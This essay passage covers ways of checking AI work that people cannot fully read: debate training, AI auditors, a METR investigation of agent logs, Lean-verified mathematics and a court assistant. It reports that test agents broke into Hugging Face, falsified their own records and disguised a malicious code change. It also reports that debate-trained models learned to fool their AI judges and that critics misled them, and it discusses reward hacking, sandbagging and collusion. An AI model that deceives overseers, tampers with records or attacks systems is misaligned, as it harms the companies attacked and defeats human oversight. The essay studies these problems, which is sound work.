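Kenton and colleagues tested whether training converges by pitting earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40 percent, and the two didn't keep forgetting and relearning old skills. But Alice settled below the accuracy that true answers produced, and the team can't explain why.

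Exploration is harder to test. Alice learned to disregard an instruction to be wrong, but only after producing some right answers that training could reward. A model that deliberately never showed its best work would give training nothing to reinforce. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters try as hard as they can to win, and that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They therefore propose starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude.

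Prover-estimator debate offers a theoretical answer to obfuscated arguments if its stability condition holds. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first complete implementation of the protocol with language models and reinforcement learning. They tested it on long reasoning tasks with verifiable answers and report misaligned incentives, even though they had designed the rewards to match the theory. The training experiments of 2026 did not test the remaining condition, good human input, because all their judges were models.

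Researchers disagree deeply about whether methods like these can work at all for systems far beyond human ability. In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the 2018 debate proposal, discussed the question on stage with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expects superalignment, the alignment of such systems, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

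The training results support pessimism, since in every setup the DeepMind team tried, a model trained alone against an AI judge learned to fool it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model under strong training pressure will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. A person who can't follow the work would presumably be easier to fool than a model that can solve two-thirds of the problems.

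Irving's 2018 proposal addresses this by giving the judge a critic as capable as the author, so the judge's help improves along with the AI. But a more capable critic is also better at misleading the judge, and critics in both 2026 experiments learned to do it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that developers discard the critic after training and keep an author whose answers had to withstand its attacks. This works only while right answers withstand those attacks more often than wrong ones. Right answers did so in competition mathematics, with judges that could follow at least some of the argument. A harder test would use a judge that can solve almost none of the problems and compare how often right and wrong answers survive as the critic improves.

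## Checking more work than anyone can read

Outside the laboratory, people already have to judge more work than they can read, often without an answer key. Three cases from 2026 show how they do this: an investigation of AI agents' logs, a large release of AI-written mathematics, and a trial of an AI assistant for court files.

### Thirteen hundred agent logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. Among other things, they wanted to know whether the agents had worked together and whether they had tried to hide what they did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the researchers had about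 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning to check, along with over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They had six days on OpenAI's premises. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and even if each had been only one million tokens long, one person would have needed over thirty working years to read them all.

AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading. In twelve sweeps, they searched all the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving people or tampering with records, and rated each example from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated examples and a random sample of the rest, then wrote up their conclusions. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of AI credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

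The researchers read many of the messages themselves, and passages from many transcripts, though an AI had usually picked the passages. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found that the times the AI had reconstructed were accurate to within a few minutes.

For their most useful check, they drew a random sample of 100 messages and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each message's author. They had only about 285 transcripts at that stage, and the search found authors for only 3 of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. A more detailed search by OpenAI found 6. Both results showed that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts, and OpenAI then shared a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the AI traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked another 6 to an agent in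 the set. METR concludes that these agents were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the message board. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4.7 percent, so the sample only just supports the 95 percent figure, and only if the AI's matches are right.

Some of the AI's errors were discovered late. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first sweep for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own records, and a later sweep for tampering led to the discovery of at least 96 successful cases. In one transcript, an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The AI that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI reviewing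 the episode suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

The researchers couldn't spot-check everything because the AI's reports, like the logs, were long and hard to follow, and often didn't highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve sweeps, they didn't have time to read much of the final analysis. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. They saw no sign of this, but they weren't confident they would have noticed, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but they say that without AI the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

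### Counting bad behaviour and catching it

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on human-labelled transcripts that METR released in 2025. When the auditors were set to wrongly flag 5 percent of innocent transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and around 80 percent of the sandbagging (hiding an ability). Hall and Thompson describe the work as a pilot and conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet good enough for uses that require catching nearly every case.

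An invented example shows why these jobs differ. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with those error rates flags 80 of the 100, plus 495 innocent transcripts. A person who reads all 575 finds one real case in every seven, and never sees the 20 that the auditor missed. Yet she can estimate the total without reading any of them:

share of bad transcripts = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

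Here that is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1 percent, which is correct. When bad behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the auditor's false-alarm rate on these transcripts were 4.5 percent and she still assumed 5, she would estimate 0.3 percent. She needs error rates measured on transcripts like these.

### What a proof checker guarantees

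On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

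A theorem in Lean is an exact statement that relies on formal definitions and assumptions. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows, by fixed rules, from those assumptions, Lean's axioms and results it has already checked. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows, unless the kernel has a bug or someone has added an axiom. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, so additions are easy to find. The kernel checks every page of a long proof equally strictly, and a persuasive author cannot influence the result.

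The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Someone could write the pump solution in Lean as "if two pumps fail independently, each with probability 0.1, then at least one works with probability at least 0.95". Lean would accept a proof of this, because the true figure is 0.99. The engineer would no longer need to read the twelve steps, but she would still have to notice the word "independently" and remember that her pumps share a power supply.

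A formal statement can also be empty. If a typo gives the same pump a failure chance of both 10 and 20 percent, no pump fits the assumptions, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. In research mathematics, the meaning of one line may depend on many definitions, any of which can contain such a mistake. It helps to have someone who hasn't read the paper translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, so that the author can compare the translation with the paper. It also helps to check that at least one familiar example satisfies the assumptions.

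### What mathematicians found

In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, anyone who reads the paper to understand the verified proof is reading a different argument, which Lean has not checked.

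A proof checker can't settle whether a theorem deserves its description, even when the formal statement matches the paper. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who released it about a month later. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit of Columbia University says the committee's assessment of the main result mostly checks that the Lean version agrees with the claims in ordinary language. He disputes the claims themselves. OpenAI described another part of the manuscript as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of particles, but Woit objects that the construction lacks the Higgs field that theory requires.

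Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

The October manuscripts also contained ordinary errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae says outside experts spotted the error behind the withdrawals.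 The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the release, but the error rate is unknown because many of the others still await independent checks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the more than half of the results that have no Lean proof.

People may struggle to reach any verdict on some of those. In *"Matematicalipse"?*, an article reprinted by Superinteressante, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it incomprehensible. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, it called at least one prominent result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Without such an audit, she can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the AI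 that produced the result is wrong.

### A court assistant that cites the file

The third case has reliable labels and a comparison group, but the work under review didn't come from an AI. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the other side a default judgment. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check whether a company collecting a debt has met over a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10 percent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 percent had errors that the company should have corrected first.

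Their assistant reviews about 55 pages per case and assesses whether the file meets each of seven requirements. It first finds quotations in the file and verifies them, then writes a recommendation from them. The user sees each quotation highlighted in the original document. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. Accuracy improved most on requirements that took a lot of searching, with up to 62 percent fewer errors. The students had more time and resources than court staff do, so the benefit could be larger at work, but nobody has measured it there.

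Three trained research assistants reviewed each case, spending an average of 14 minutes on it, and their majority decision became the reference label. Before the vote, they agreed on 88 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the requirement. For two of the seven requirements, a copy of the credit agreement and a sworn declaration, they found every file valid. A reviewer who approved everything would score 100 percent on those two, so the cases can't show whether the AI assistant helps people notice that either document is missing.

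The result supports the earlier evidence that people are more accurate when they have quotations they can look up. It is weaker evidence about checking AI reasoning, because the law specifies what a valid filing must contain, and the proof is either in the file or not. Mistakes in these filings are mostly gaps and inconsistencies, whereas training can select for AI errors that reviewers overlook. The students did have to judge the assistant's recommendations, which are AI output. But beating unaided reviewers doesn't by itself show that they caught the assistant's mistakes, since copying its recommendations could also have raised their scores.

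### How many findings to check by hand

Most people who use AI to go through a mass of material have no reference labels, so they have to check a sample themselves. Suppose an AI reports 5,000 findings from a set of logs, each a specific claim such as "this agent tried to delete a message". A person draws 300 at random, compares each with the log and finds no errors. If a share p of all the findings is wrong, the chance of such a clean sample is about

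(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 0.01 this is 4.9 percent. If 1 percent or more of the findings were wrong, she would see a clean sample less than once in 20 tries, so she can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. For clean samples of other sizes, dividing 3 by the number of findings checked gives nearly the same upper limit as the exact formula, unless the sample is very small.

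| Findings checked | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1 |

These figures assume that she draws from the complete list of findings and that each is equally likely to be chosen. Reading the examples an AI picks as most interesting, as METR's researchers often had to, can show whether those examples are correct, but it doesn't give an error rate for the rest. She also has to set the sample size beforehand. If she finds an error among the first 300 and keeps drawing until the figure looks acceptable, the 95 percent no longer applies.

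The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error she sees. If she notices only 60 percent of them, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.7 percent, and if she notices only a third, up to 3 percent. Adding a few false findings to the sample without telling her which they are would show how many she catches.

Opening only 30 logs and checking ten findings in each would save her time, but if the AI misunderstood a log, all ten findings from it could be wrong together. In the worst case, checking all 300 is no more informative than checking 30 separate findings, and the limit rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. Drawing the 300 from the whole list avoids this, but she would have to open many more logs.

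Even if every finding she samples is correct, she still doesn't know what the AI failed to report. To estimate that, she has to take a second random sample, from the parts of the logs where the AI found nothing, and read it in full. This is slower but often matters more. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have confirmed every example from their first sweep for deception and still missed the falsified records.

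Even a low error rate may be too high. An error rate of 1 percent across 5,000 findings means 50 mistakes, and if the conclusion depends on a handful of findings, someone should check each of those, whatever the sample shows. In mathematics, checking one proof can take an expert weeks, so a sample of 300 is impractical. If a sample of 20 proofs contained no errors, 14 percent of the rest could still be wrong.

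### Whether people can still explain the work

Sampling depends on people who can recognize errors, and people who approve AI work all day may gradually understand less of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Their position paper proposes comprehension audits, which test the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research instead of the work itself.

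Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The people who directed it would then explain it to the auditors without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. As a group, they would need a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behavior and the process that produced it, and good familiarity with the results. They would not have to explain the model's behavior beyond what the field understands. If they failed, they would have to stop developing the contribution and hold back any release that depends on it until they had fixed the problem. They could appeal, but after repeated failures their unit would lose its permission to release anything.

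Because the auditors examine only a sample, the method could work even when nobody can review everything. The threat of an audit might also make people read more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. But nobody has yet shown that comprehension audits reduce undetected errors. A team could prepare a good explanation from an AI's summary the night before the audit. It could also understand the design thoroughly and still overlook a fault in the code, so an audit can't replace checking the work.

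### Whether practice with AI weakens checking

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) reviews experiments on how well people perform without AI after using it. In one, school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam without it than students who had practised alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. In another, management consultants did data-science tasks better while they had GPT-4, but afterwards they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging than those who learned it without AI.

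These experiments mostly show people failing to learn something new, not experts losing a skill they already have. An observational study of colonoscopy reports that practising doctors lost skill, but without random assignment, other changes could explain the loss. The study most similar to checking AI's claims followed people for a month. Talking to an AI improved their judgments at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell. This study also had no comparison group.

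Trattner has tested his own theory only in simulations so far, and the preprint describing it has not been peer reviewed. The theory predicts that people keep the ability to judge claims mainly through the checks they carry out themselves. An assistant that is nearly always right could therefore harm their skills more than one known to make mistakes, because people have less reason to check it. As a remedy, he suggests asking people for something the AI's verdict doesn't contain, so that they can't answer by copying it. After the assistant rejects the pump solution, for example, the engineer might have to say which change to the plant would make the solution valid: larger pumps, separate power supplies or more frequent inspections.

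Answering before the AI does may not be enough to preserve her skill, even if it reduces over-reliance at the time. Trattner cites three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. People who saw the explanation without a recommendation did learn from it.

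An organisation can test whether its reviewers are losing the ability to check work by having them review a few cases with known answers every month without AI help. The cases have to be new and about equally hard each time. Some should contain faults that the AI usually catches, since reviewers have stopped looking for those.
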